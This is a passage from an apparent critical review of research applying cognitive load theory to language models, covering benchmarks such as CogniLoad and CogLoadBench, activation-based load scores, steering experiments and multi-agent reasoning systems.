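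Of their objections, the most important for working memory is that the brain keeps information active through loops between its regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. They also suggested testing whether the J-space helps a model carry information across a delay. In a preliminary version of this test, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. This resembles holding something in mind, except that "violin" was still in the context window.

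### Notes on paper

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content while Sonnet solved school maths problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, so written steps seem to replace some of the J-space's role. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may count as one way a model uses its workspace. This is the best argument for comparing a chain of thought to working memory, since people also use working memory to carry one result into the next step.

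As a store, though, a chain of thought is much more like notes on paper. The words don't fade, they aren't limited to a few items, and the model can go back to any of them. Other people can also read and change them. But writing leaves a lot out. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream at each position has thousands of numbers. If someone could follow the cups only by writing down the ball's position after every swap, we would say the notes made up for a limit in their working memory.

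The J-space is a better candidate for working memory, because it holds a small amount of unwritten information that the model uses to reason. But the model has to write something down once it runs out of layers, while a person can keep thinking about such information without writing anything.

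## Changing the load of a prompt

One way to test cognitive load theory on a language model is to keep the question the same, make the prompt more demanding in one respect, and count the errors. Several researchers have tried this, and more demanding prompts usually lower accuracy. It is less clear that "load" explains the loss. To do so, it would have to be a better predictor of which changes cause more errors than plainer descriptions such as "longer", "ambiguous" or "full of competing rules".

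### A logic puzzle with three settings

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) is a set of logic puzzles designed around the theory's three kinds of load. Each puzzle introduces several people, lists statements that change their clothes or habits, and ends with a question about one of the people.

In one example, Brent starts with green socks and purple gloves, and he last listened to classical music. In the first statement, everyone in green socks listens to electronic music, so Brent's last music is now electronic. In the second, everyone who has purple gloves and last listened to classical music gets yellow gloves. Brent no longer qualifies, so his gloves stay purple. If the two statements were swapped, he would get yellow gloves. After 20 statements, the model must say what colour his socks are. It has to track his gloves and music too, because later changes to his socks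 can depend on them.

Three settings control the puzzle:

| Setting | What it controls | Values tested | Intended load |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Number of people, attributes and possible values, and the most conditions and changes in a statement | 1 to 10 | Intrinsic |
| N | Number of statements | 20 to 250 | Germane (a stand-in) |
| ρ | Percentage of statements that apply to the person in the question | 5 to 95 | Extraneous (higher when ρ is low) |

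Brent's puzzle has d = 3, so there are three people with three attributes each, and each attribute has four possible values. With N = 20 and ρ = 50%, ten of the 20 statements apply to Brent. Each person can be in 4³ = 64 states. At d = 10, each person can be in 11¹⁰ states, or about 26 billion.

Kaiser and colleagues tested 13 reasoning models on 14,000 puzzles each and another nine on 1,400 each. Accuracy fell as d rose. GPT-5 solved all but one of its puzzles at d = 1 and 82% at d = 10, while 12 of the 22 models solved fewer than half at d = 5. The number of statements had a larger effect. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of puzzles with 20 statements, 87% with 50, 56% with 100 and 27% with 250. Only GPT-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) solved more than half of the puzzles with 250 statements.

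To compare the settings, Kaiser and colleagues fitted this equation to each model's results:

ln(odds) = β₀ + β_d·d + β_N·log₁₀N + β_ρ·ρ + β_ρ²·ρ²

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For GPT-5, β_d is −0.39 and β_N is −5.11, so raising d from 1 to 10 divides the odds by about 33, and raising N from 20 to 250 divides them by about 270.

A larger N makes the puzzle longer and also adds work, because each extra statement is another change that the model has to check. Its effect therefore differs from the effect of length alone, which Du and colleagues studied with blank filler. The settings also aren't fully separate, because a higher d makes the prompt longer. A statement has one condition and one change at d = 1 but an average of 5.5 of each at d = 10.

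Some of the errors came from a token limit rather than from reasoning. Kaiser and colleagues limited the prompt and reply to about 32,000 tokens in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 349 of its 1,400 puzzles wrong, and it reached the limit in 317 of those cases. A higher limit might have prevented most of these errors. Qwen3-32B almost never reached the limit, but on puzzles with 250 statements it gave the wrong attribute for the person in the question in 2,541 of 3,500 cases. Those errors look like real failures to keep track of the attributes.

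### Why a few relevant statements can be easier than many

Most models were least accurate when ρ, the share of relevant statements, was between 25% and 50%, and did better at both ends. GPT-5's accuracy was 97% at the low end, 89% in the middle and 91% at the high end. If irrelevant statements impose load, accuracy should have been lowest when ρ was 5% and risen steadily as ρ grew. Kaiser and colleagues call the U-shape surprising and conclude that a medium density of distractors is especially hard for models.

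The way they built the puzzles offers a simpler explanation. Because N stays the same, lowering ρ adds distractors but also removes relevant statements. With 20 statements and ρ = 5%, only one statement applies to Brent. At d = 3, there is a one-in-three chance that it leaves his socks alone, and if it does change them, there is a one-in-four chance that the new colour matches the old one. A model that ignored every statement and repeated his original sock colour would therefore be right about half the time:

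1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

At ρ = 95%, 19 of the 20 statements apply to Brent, so the last sock change is almost certainly his, and a model could just report that colour. Neither shortcut works well at intermediate values of ρ.

Nobody has tested whether models take these shortcuts, but the explanation fits another result. With 250 statements, the U-shape mostly disappeared, and accuracy was flat or rose slightly with ρ. In a puzzle that long, about 12 statements apply to Brent even at ρ = 5%, so his original sock colour is a much worse guess.

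Changing ρ changes more than extraneous load. A cleaner experiment would keep the relevant statements fixed, add distractors, and compare the results with those from a prompt that had the same amount of harmless filler.

### Germane load without learning

N is harder to defend as a proxy for germane load, because germane load is meant to produce lasting schemas. Kaiser and colleagues reason that a longer puzzle forces a model to maintain a coherent picture of the situation and build an efficient schema for it. But the model's weights stay fixed, so working through a thousand puzzles in separate prompts makes it no better at them.

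A model could still learn something within one puzzle, such as a quick way to spot the statements that matter. If it does, it should make fewer errors per statement near the end of a long puzzle than near the beginning. Accuracy on the final question can't show whether this happens.

N also behaves unlike germane load. Instructors want learners to use more working memory for learning because they should then do better, but in *CogniLoad* a higher N only made models do worse. At ρ = 50%, raising N from 20 to 250 statements increases both the number of relevant statements and the number of distractors from 10 to 125. By the benchmark's own definitions, this adds both intrinsic load and distraction, so it would be simpler to call N the number of steps.

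Kaiser and colleagues partly concede this. They call their use of N "an abstraction" and say that load in a model takes the form of computational constraints, not the limits of a biological working memory. They ask for research that connects the theory's terms to direct measurements of what happens inside models.

### The same problem in different presentations

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, left intrinsic and germane load aside and tried to change only the presentation. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, has three families of problems:

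- **Mathematics.** Julia has 276 tarts, gives away 4 sets of 11, gets 19 back and loses 10. How many does she have now? (241)
- **Context.** The sediment Wesalu becomes Wigaha, which becomes Huna, and so on through five steps to Sexefe. Which sediment came first? (Wesalu)
- **Analogy.** Nevada has the code "ho" and Las Vegas "!ho", and two more pairs follow the same rule. If New York has the code "go", what is Buffalo's? ("!go")

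The target problem usually appears among distractors, which are other problems from the same family. The prompt repeats the target question at the end and tells the model to answer only that question. Gupta and colleagues changed the presentation by adding more distractors, making the distractors more similar to the target, setting a secondary task, shuffling the lines, or replacing an explicit detail with one the model had to infer. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems per family for each kind of change.

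The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, before and after each change.

| Change | Mathematics | Context | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no distractors to 49 (19 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Distractors more similar to the target | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Secondary task: remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5 | 97.2 → 95.9 | 45.0 → 38.5 |
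| Secondary task: count a word | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Secondary task: multiply two numbers | 88.3 → 85.1 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 45.0 → 38.6 |
| Lines shuffled within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| Lines shuffled across all problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Explicit detail replaced | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

No secondary task lowered performance by more than 6.5 points in any family. Shuffling the lines across problems lowered it by 34.4 points in mathematics, and replacing an explicit detail lowered it by 36.9 points in the context problems.

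Psychologists use secondary tasks to fill up people's working memory, so if models had a similar store, these tasks should have made them perform much worse. The memory task was to remember the words "TIGER, RED, JULY" and repeat them at the end of the reply. But the model can look the words up in the prompt after it has answered. A load this small did little harm to people's performance in Baddeley and Hitch's experiments either. A harder version would be more informative, but the model could still look up the words.

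The shuffled lines fit the theory better. People learn less when they have to combine information from separate places, and models also did worse when related lines were far apart. The loss doesn't come from length, because both versions contain the same lines. But the size of the loss depends on how easily the model can tell which lines belong together. In the context problems, every substance has its own name, so a model can follow the chain from name to name in any order, and shuffling across problems lowered scores by only 14.2 points. In mathematics, the model has to find a few lines about Julia's tarts among those of nine other problems. This seems more like a search problem than a full memory. The prompt also called for only a brief explanation, and a model with room to copy out the lines in order might have done much better.

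Replacing an explicit detail may have introduced ambiguity. In the context problems, Gupta and colleagues replaced the name of one substance with "the latter", so a model that connects statements by matching names would lose the connection. In the mathematics problems, they replaced Julia's name with a phrase like "the first person mentioned". They consider the answer still unambiguous, but the prompt contains ten problems, so a model could take the phrase to mean the first person in the whole prompt. In the analogy problems, they hid all but one of the coded answers in the examples, which removes evidence for the rule as well as changing the presentation.

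It may also be unclear which rule to follow in the analogy problems. Every distractor shows examples of a rule, and the similar distractors use the same kind of pair as the target, such as a state and a city, but with a different rule. The prompt template doesn't appear to tell the model which examples to follow. Accuracy with similar distractors was 21.0%, lower than the 33% a model would get by picking one of the three possible rules at random. The models were probably following the distractors' rules, which is reasonable if most of the examples use them.

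Two results go against a simple load account. Accuracy on the context problems rose by 4 points when the distractors were more similar to the target, and by 2.9 points when the number of distractors went from none to four. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 13.5 points with four distractors, perhaps because the extra chains helped it recognise the format. Gupta and colleagues explain the effect of similarity by noting that the names in the question already identify the right chain. This is sensible, but the explanation relies entirely on names and competing rules and doesn't need the concept of load.

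Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models on questions about real documents. They scored answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. Adding irrelevant material lowered the average score by 26.9 points to 47.5 on legal contracts, and by 22.0 points to 23.7 on scientific papers. So the problem isn't confined to small models or artificial puzzles. But the extra material also made the prompts much longer, and there was no comparison with neutral filler of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from irrelevance and how much from length.

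### Irrelevant text and neutral filler

In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) aimed for a length-matched comparison. The benchmark, the Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation, has 200 questions that require combining facts from company filings, Wikipedia and other sources. Adapala presented them in four ways: with only the relevant passages, with neutral filler added, with irrelevant passages mixed in among the relevant ones, and with all the irrelevant passages at the start. Irrelevant text made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the load.

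Only one of the five models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave clear results. It answered 85% of questions correctly when given only the relevant passages. When irrelevant passages were mixed in, its score fell to 82%, 78% and then 72% as the share of irrelevant text rose. It scored 82% with neutral filler, and Adapala concludes that length alone doesn't explain the decline.

But the filler was also irrelevant, so the experiment compares two kinds of irrelevant text. The filler was material such as sentences from old literature, while the irrelevant passages came from unrelated documents. If the passages do more harm than the filler, the likely reason is that they contain facts a model could mistake for the ones it needs. That would be competition between similar items, a more specific explanation than overload.

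GPT-4o's score fell from 65% to 55%, but the trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and about 32% of its replies initially left out the final answer. Better prompts and processing cut the share of unusable replies to 12%. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B scored exactly 0% in every condition, including the one with no irrelevant text.

Adapala takes the zeros to mean that the questions had too much intrinsic load for these models. But the models may have failed for a reason unrelated to load, such as the format of their answers, since the scoring required an exact match. It would be odd for a 70-billion-parameter model to get none of 200 questions right, especially as the benchmark included easier questions so that smaller models would score above zero. Either way, these models' results can't show the effect of extra load, because their scores started at 0% and couldn't fall.

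The statistics have problems too. Adapala ran each question ten times but set the models to avoid randomness, so the repeats add little independent evidence. The reported slope for Gemini is a loss of 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of irrelevant text. That should produce an 18-point fall as irrelevant text rises from 20% to 80%, but the reported averages fall by 10 points.

Adapala also gives a formula for overload, which he calls context saturation:

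saturation = 1 if L_int + L_ext > W, otherwise 0

Here L_int is the number of relevant tokens, L_ext the number of distracting tokens and W the model's working-memory capacity. Nobody has measured W, so the formula can't be used to predict when a model will fail. It also predicts a sharp drop in performance at some point, but Gemini's performance declined gradually. Because both kinds of load are counts of tokens, the formula adds little to the claim that too much text hurts performance.

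### How many instructions a model can follow

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure how much load a model can handle, counted in rules that each replace one word with another. The model applies the rules to a random stream of short nouns. For example, the rule "reign → steal" turns "reign cab reign luck" into "steal cab steal luck". Each position has one correct word, so a program can score each replacement separately.

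The task is this dull because ordinary instructions interfere with each other. Kutomanov cites data on a rule that limits lines of computer code to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside five other style rules. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the figures were 99% and 20%. Overload may not be the only cause, because all six rules apply to the same code and satisfying one can make another harder to satisfy. Counting instructions therefore doesn't separate the model's limit from the growing difficulty of the task. The dull task avoids this problem because replacing one word, such as "lake", doesn't make it harder to replace another, such as "reign".

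Kutomanov sent GPT-4o mini 2,958 requests, which gave 642,430 replacements to score. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number of rules fell to about 18 or 19.

This is a much better measurement than most in the field, since another researcher can generate new texts and check the number, but it is less certain what it measures. Kutomanov says that errors most likely reflect how many correspondences the model can hold and apply at once. But a limit purely on holding rules shouldn't halve because more of the words need replacing. The rules also stay in the prompt throughout, so the model only has to find the right one for each word. It could fail by confusing one rule with another, as models did with values in Wang and Sun's lists, or by losing its place in the text. The scoring program counts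 a replacement as wrong if a missing or extra word earlier in the line makes the position impossible to match.

The result covers one small model, and the figure depends on the 95% threshold. It also shouldn't be compared with Miller's seven or Cowan's four, which are estimates of human working memory, because someone with the list of rules in front of them could probably apply 38 of them correctly, though slowly. "Instruction capacity" is a good name for a measured limit, and using it doesn't require assuming that the model has a working memory.

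### Doing sums while reading

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) comes closest to a laboratory test of load in people. In human experiments on divided attention, people remember words while checking sums. Emura and Sugawara put the sum inside the sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", where the reader has to add 5 and 6.

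They wanted to know whether load changes how a model reads. When people are under pressure, they rely more on what is likely to be true and less on grammar. They may take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. Emura and Sugawara asked yes-or-no questions about plausible and implausible sentences under three conditions: the sentence alone (single), the sentence with sums that the model should ignore (noisy), and the sentence with sums that the model had to solve before answering (dual). They measured the extra effect of solving the sums as

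D = (P − I)_dual − (P − I)_noisy

where P and I are accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences. A positive D means that solving the sums hurt implausible sentences more than plausible ones. They also compared the dual condition with the single one in the same way.

The noisy condition is the best feature of the design because it separates the effect of doing a second task from the effect of the clutter that task adds to the text. Of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed the predicted pattern, each in four of six sentence types, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% throughout. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, accuracy generally fell when the sums were added, and having to solve them made no significant further difference, so the jumbled text is enough to explain the results for these four models.

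The other three also have simple alternative explanations. A model in the dual condition writes out the sums before it answers, which puts more text between the sentence and the question. The errors were also most common in sentences such as passives, whose meaning depends on small words like "was" and "by" that are easy to miss among numbers. Finally, the models may tend to answer "no" to strange questions. All seven showed a bigger gap between plausible and implausible sentences in the dual condition when the right answer to a question like "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?" was "yes", but only GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini did when it was "no".

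Emura and Sugawara also removed every trial in which the model got a sum wrong, to make sure the models were doing the arithmetic. But if two tasks share a limited resource, doing both at once should produce some wrong sums, and the filter discards those trials.

Kutomanov describes a related 2026 experiment in which Mittal combined rules about the form of an answer with a second task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Models followed the rules 2–21% less often, and one model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 93% to 27%. When a prompt had many requirements, repeating the instruction at the end often restored compliance to 90–100%. Repetition makes the prompt longer without reducing the work, so at least some of the loss probably came from failing to use an instruction given much earlier.

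### What people would do with the same prompts

Of these researchers, only Emura and Sugawara gave people the same material as the models. They recruited 33 native English speakers and kept the 14 who passed the checks they also applied to models.

| | Single | Noisy | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible sentences | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible sentences | 92% | 84% | 75% |

The gap between the two kinds of sentence grew from 2.5 points in the single condition to 3.5 in the noisy one and 6.4 in the dual one. The theory predicts an increase, but 14 people are too few for a firm conclusion, and Emura and Sugawara ran no statistical tests on the human data. People also got 13 points worse at plausible sentences, so most of their decline was unrelated to plausibility.

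Gupta and colleagues took each of their five changes from research on people and predicted how people would respond to the same prompts, but they left the human study for later. For example, they expect people to make more errors when the distractors resemble the target. On the context problems, models made fewer errors when this was the case. This may be a real difference from people, or people may also find those problems easier because the names stand out.

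It is hard to compare people and models fairly. To match a model, a person would need to be able to reread the page, and to match a reasoning model they would also need paper to write on. But someone who tracked Brent's socks through 250 statements that way would need little working memory, and taking the page away would give them a different task from the model's.

Whether a model shows the human pattern also depends on its strength. *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (2026) found that most models, like people, did worse on difficult sentences than on easier versions of them. The weakest models did badly on both and the strongest did well on both, so neither showed the human pattern. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from choosing a model of middling ability. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that existing data on how people and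 models differ in language comprehension are "very partial" and that researchers will need new human experiments. Experiments on load would have to compare people with several models of different strengths, or the choice of model could decide the result.

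## Load scores computed from a model's activations

A wrong answer doesn't show that a prompt overloaded a model. To avoid the circular reasoning that de Jong criticised in studies of people, researchers need a quantity inside the model that they can measure without checking the answer. That quantity must also be more than a proxy for difficulty or length.

### Simple proxies

The simplest candidate for a load score is prompt length in tokens. Adding distractors increases it, but so does adding a helpful explanation, and shuffling the lines doesn't change it.

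Output entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ_v p_v ln p_v

where p_v is the probability of token v. It is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. A prompt such as "Name a fruit" can produce high entropy because it has many good answers, yet it demands very little. A model can also be sure of a wrong answer, as the larger models were in Hu and Frank's problems with tempting answers.

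The logit gap is a related measure. A logit is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability, and the gap is

z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂)

where 1 and 2 are the two most likely tokens. A gap of 3 makes the first token about 20 times as likely as the second. A small gap could be a sign of load, but it also occurs when either "big" or "large" would fit the sentence.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, usually the correct answer:

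PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ln P(w_i))

where N is the number of tokens in the text and P(w_i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. A short, clear question about an obscure fact can have a high-perplexity answer simply because the model never learned the fact. Perplexity also requires the correct answer, so it can't warn anyone about load in advance.

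Shang and colleagues measured perplexity in Mistral-7B as they added longer and longer instructions to questions. For questions that needed expert knowledge, the perplexity of the correct answer fell from 120.5 with no instructions to 85.4 with a request for careful step-by-step thinking, then rose to 100.7 with the longest instructions. For easy questions, it rose only from 3.37 to 3.46. They attribute the fall to reduced load and the rises to extraneous load. But instructions also indicate what kind of answer should follow, so a request for step-by-step thinking could make a carefully reasoned answer more predictable without making the question less demanding.

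Shang and colleagues also found that attention entropy rose from 4.44 to 6.10 across four levels of arithmetic difficulty. Longer prompts tend to raise this entropy, so the comparison depends on prompts being equally long across levels. They say in one place that they matched lengths across levels, and in another that they matched them within each level. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because adding reasoning steps made the text longer but lowered the entropy slightly, by 0.18 at the hardest level. A measure that rises with harder arithmetic also can't separate load caused by poor presentation from the difficulty of the problem.

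### Thirty features and a classifier

Gupta and colleagues designed their Extraneous Load Score to respond to presentation and not to difficulty. The model first reads the prompt once, without writing an answer, while the researchers record the residual stream at every layer and token. From these vectors they compute 30 features:

| Family | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 5 | The average length of the vectors |
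| Sparsity and spread | 11 | Whether a few large numbers dominate the vectors, and how many directions the vectors spread over |
| Stability | 12 | How much the average vector changes from one layer to the next |
| Alignment | 2 | How closely the context's average vector points the same way as the question's |

Each feature covers the context, the final question or the whole prompt, and most are averages over a group of layers. One stability feature, for example, is the drift

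1 − cos(m_ℓ, m_ℓ₊₁)

where m_ℓ is the average vector at layer ℓ. Drift is 0 if the average vector keeps its direction from one layer to the next and 1 if it turns through a right angle.

A small neural network with two hidden layers then turns the 30 features into a score between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their five language models, using matched prompts from CogLoadBench. The target was 0 for the low-load version of each problem and 1 for the high-load version. They tested each network on problems left out of its training data.

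The table shows how well each measure distinguished the two versions, given as the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Measure | More distractors | Similar distractors | Secondary task | Shuffled lines | Detail replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 1.000 | 0.488 | 0.787 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Output entropy | 0.492 | 0.526 | 0.623 | 0.606 | 0.545 |
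| Logit gap | 0.537 | 0.523 | 0.583 | 0.603 | 0.544 |
| Trained probe | 1.000 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.641 |
| Extraneous Load Score | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.705 |

The comparison with entropy and the logit gap is uneven, because the score was trained on labelled examples and those two measures were not. The probe is a fairer comparison. Gupta and colleagues trained it on the residual stream at the last token of the question. It did as well as the score on three of the five changes and worse on similar distractors and replaced details, although it used only one token position.

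Length can also influence the score indirectly, even though Gupta and colleagues left out token counts. One of the spread features is

(Σ_i s_i)² / Σ_i s_i²

where the s_i measure how far the vectors spread in each direction. With n equal values this comes to n, and n can't exceed the number of tokens (the researchers sample at most 512). A longer text can therefore have a higher value. This can't explain the result for shuffled lines, where both versions are the same length and the score still reached 0.998.

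### New tasks and harder problems

The score partly carried over to new kinds of problem. When Gupta and colleagues trained it on two of their three problem families and tested it on the third, the AUC was 0.81 for context problems, 0.76 for mathematics and 0.71 for analogies.

They then made problems harder without changing how they presented them. In an easy math problem, Ravi gives away 63 stickers, while in the harder version he gives away 7 boxes of 9. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 16.9 points on average. The easy analogies added symbols, while the harder ones shifted letters along the alphabet, turning "xyz" into "yza". Accuracy on analogies fell by 56.6 points, to 0.8%. The load score barely changed. As a share of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts, it rose by 6.1% in mathematics and fell by 6.2% in analogies. The largest shift for any one model was 16.7%, for Qwen3-4B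 in mathematics.

This is the best evidence for the score, because a measure of difficulty should have risen sharply in both tests. But a network that had only learned to recognise distractors, extra tasks and shuffled lines would also have passed, because the harder problems had the same layout as the easy ones and added none of these features.

### One load or five

According to cognitive load theory, different kinds of bad presentation do harm because they use up the same limited working memory. If something similar happens in a model, a network that has learned to detect four of the five changes should also detect the fifth. Gupta and colleagues tested this by leaving each change out of training in turn, then adding a few matched pairs of prompts that contained it.

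| Change | Left out of training | Four pairs added | Fully included |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similar distractors | 0.579 | 0.755 | 0.933 |
| Secondary task | 0.458 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Shuffled lines | 0.754 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Detail replaced | 0.470 | 0.539 | 0.718 |
| Mean | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.930 |

For three of the five changes, the score did either little better or slightly worse than guessing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single direction in the model's activations captures every kind of extraneous load.

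Extra distractors and secondary tasks also affected the features differently. Extra distractors made the average vector much shorter and increased the change between layers. Secondary tasks had little effect on vector length and slightly reduced the change between layers. The context and the question became less aligned with each other when distractors were added, but more aligned when a secondary task was added.

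Gupta and colleagues present the fast improvement after four pairs as a practical advantage, and it is one for someone who wants to monitor prompts. It is also evidence against a single construct. Four pairs raised the AUC for secondary tasks from 0.458 to 0.971, so these prompts are very easy to recognise, but what makes them recognisable has little in common with the other four changes.

### Detecting the load or the edit

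The training labels record how the researchers changed each prompt, whether or not the change affected the model. They count the memory task as high load in mathematics and similar distractors as high load in the context problems, although neither lowered accuracy in those settings. Every prompt with the memory task also contains the same instruction, so testing the network on new problems doesn't test it on new instructions.

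The score did detect an unseen type of secondary task, as long as its training included the other two types. This suggests it detects more than a single fixed phrase. However, all three types begin with an added instruction and ask for an extra item in the reply, so the score could be detecting that shared format.

A better control would be a harmless edit, such as an added instruction that requires no work. If the score rose as much as it does for a real secondary task, it would be detecting the edit rather than load. Gupta and colleagues reformatted the prompts, for instance as JSON, and the average AUC fell only from 0.902 to between 0.866 and 0.882. But they reformatted low-load and high-load prompts alike, so this result shows that the score can still rank them in a new format, not whether a harmless change raises the score by itself.

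Gupta and colleagues also connected the features to actual errors. For each model and family of problems, they fitted a linear formula that predicts

loss = accuracy under low load − accuracy under high load

Given two conditions, such as many distractors and shuffled lines, the formula ranked the more harmful one higher 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the original score and 50% for guessing.

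Every condition appeared in both the training and the test problems, so the formula could have produced these figures by identifying a problem's condition and outputting the average loss for that condition in training. The test therefore doesn't show that the formula can predict the harm from a new kind of prompt, or which individual answers will be wrong. The test also left out the replaced details, which did the most harm on context problems and which the score detects worst.

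### Lowering the score

If the score reflects something that causes errors, lowering it inside the model should improve the answers. Gupta and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They fitted new scores for these documents and found the direction ŵ, in each of three layers, along which the residual stream h best predicted high load. While the model read the context, they replaced h with

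h + α(h·ŵ)ŵ

and rescaled the result to its original length. Before rescaling, an α of −0.5 halves the part of h that lies along ŵ, and an α of −1 removes it. They chose α using one set of examples and tested it on 300 others.

F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose by an average of 0.42 points across 12 combinations of model, document type and kind of load. Steering along a random direction lowered it by 0.03, and two standard steering methods changed it by +0.05 and −0.17.

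Gupta and colleagues give a standard error for each combination but none for the average. If the 12 results were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.16 to 0.68. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the combinations share models and documents. Only one of the 12 gains, 1.76 ± 0.71 for Qwen3-32B on contracts with similar distractors, was more than twice its standard error. A random direction gained 1.33 ± 1.12 in the same setting.

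The average gain from steering may well be real, but it is tiny compared with the loss from irrelevant passages. Adding 49 of them lowered Qwen3-14B's F1 on contracts by 29.1 points, and steering recovered 0.42 of those points. For Qwen3-32B, the loss was 26.4 points and the gain 0.87. Either the direction captures only a small part of what goes wrong, or most of the errors have another cause. Removing the irrelevant passages would be much more effective if someone can identify them.

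### Using load to save tokens

*Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (Zhang, 2025) uses load theory to make models write less. It defines intrinsic load as the complexity of the question, extraneous load as useless text in the prompt or reply, and germane load as reasoning that contributes to the answer. It proposes classifying tokens that receive little attention as extraneous and those that receive a lot as germane. This seems backwards for some distractors. Irrelevant text that receives little attention probably does little harm, while a lure in the n-back task receives a lot of attention and causes errors.

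The first version of the system doesn't compute attention scores at all. It is a series of prompts in which the model:

1. breaks the question into steps, rates its complexity from 1 to 10 and sets a token budget, perhaps 50 for an easy question and 500 for a hard one
2. extracts the relevant sentences, if there are documents to read
3. reasons through the steps within the budget and checks the answer.

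In the second version, a stronger model applies this process to many questions, and a smaller model trains on the results. The smaller model learns to give short answers to easy questions, reasoning for harder ones, and only a plan for the hardest.

The table compares both versions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (standard decoding for programming) in Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens.

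| Benchmark | Ordinary | Prompt version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.1%, 450 | 89.8%, 290 | 91.5%, 255 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 50.2%, 780 | 49.9%, 510 | 52.1%, 440 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.2%, 350 | 72.5%, 240 | 74.8%, 210 |

The savings are large, but the prompt version's token counts are doubtful. Ordinary reasoning took about 4 milliseconds per token. At that rate, the prompt version's 290 tokens on GSM8K should take 1.2 seconds, but it took 3.5 seconds, almost twice as long as ordinary reasoning. Reading several prompts accounts for some of the extra time. The count may also leave out tokens used for planning and checking.

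The trained version avoids the repeated calls and was faster than ordinary reasoning. However, Zhang took the training questions from the same benchmarks used to test it, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy. The tables don't include margins of error.

Zhang compares the system with ordinary reasoning and with speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a model without shortening its output. Neither comparison shows whether load theory helped. A prompt that asks for a brief solution, or a model trained on short solutions without load ratings, would be a useful baseline. On long documents, Zhang also compares the system with two existing tools for shortening text. The prompt version scored an F1 of 69.3, against 68.1 and 67.5 for the tools, while using slightly less text.

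The theory doesn't seem necessary for the design. Zhang's stated objective is to use as few tokens as possible while keeping quality above a threshold, and it doesn't include load. Zhang also credits earlier methods for breaking questions into parts, filtering documents and correcting answers. The theory may have led Zhang to combine them. It also gives a reason to use more tokens on harder questions, but ordinary token budgeting gives a reason to do that too.

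### Sharing the load among agents

Shang and colleagues use the theory to divide work among copies of a model, called agents. Their system, CoThinker, gives each of six agents a different thinking style for the task, and the agents answer in three rounds. After each round, another call to the model summarises where the answers agree, what each one adds and what remains unresolved. Each agent then receives the summary and three of the other agents' answers, mostly ones similar to its own. A final call combines everything into one answer. The thinking styles are meant to divide the intrinsic load, while the summary and the limit of three answers are meant to keep extraneous load down.

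The system doesn't measure load as it runs, and the perplexity results don't support the limit. When Shang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B other agents' answers to read, perplexity fell from 4.15 with one answer to 2.09 with six. If perplexity measured load, six answers would impose less load than one. Perplexity probably fell because a model that has read six answers to a question can predict another more easily.

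Tests of CoThinker used three Gemini 1.5 models and LiveBench, a benchmark with tasks in mathematics, data analysis, reasoning, language and instruction-following. The tests compared CoThinker with five baselines. Three used a single agent, which answered directly, reasoned step by step or revised its own answer. The other two were debates in which six agents read all of each other's answers. In one debate, the agents started with different strategies.

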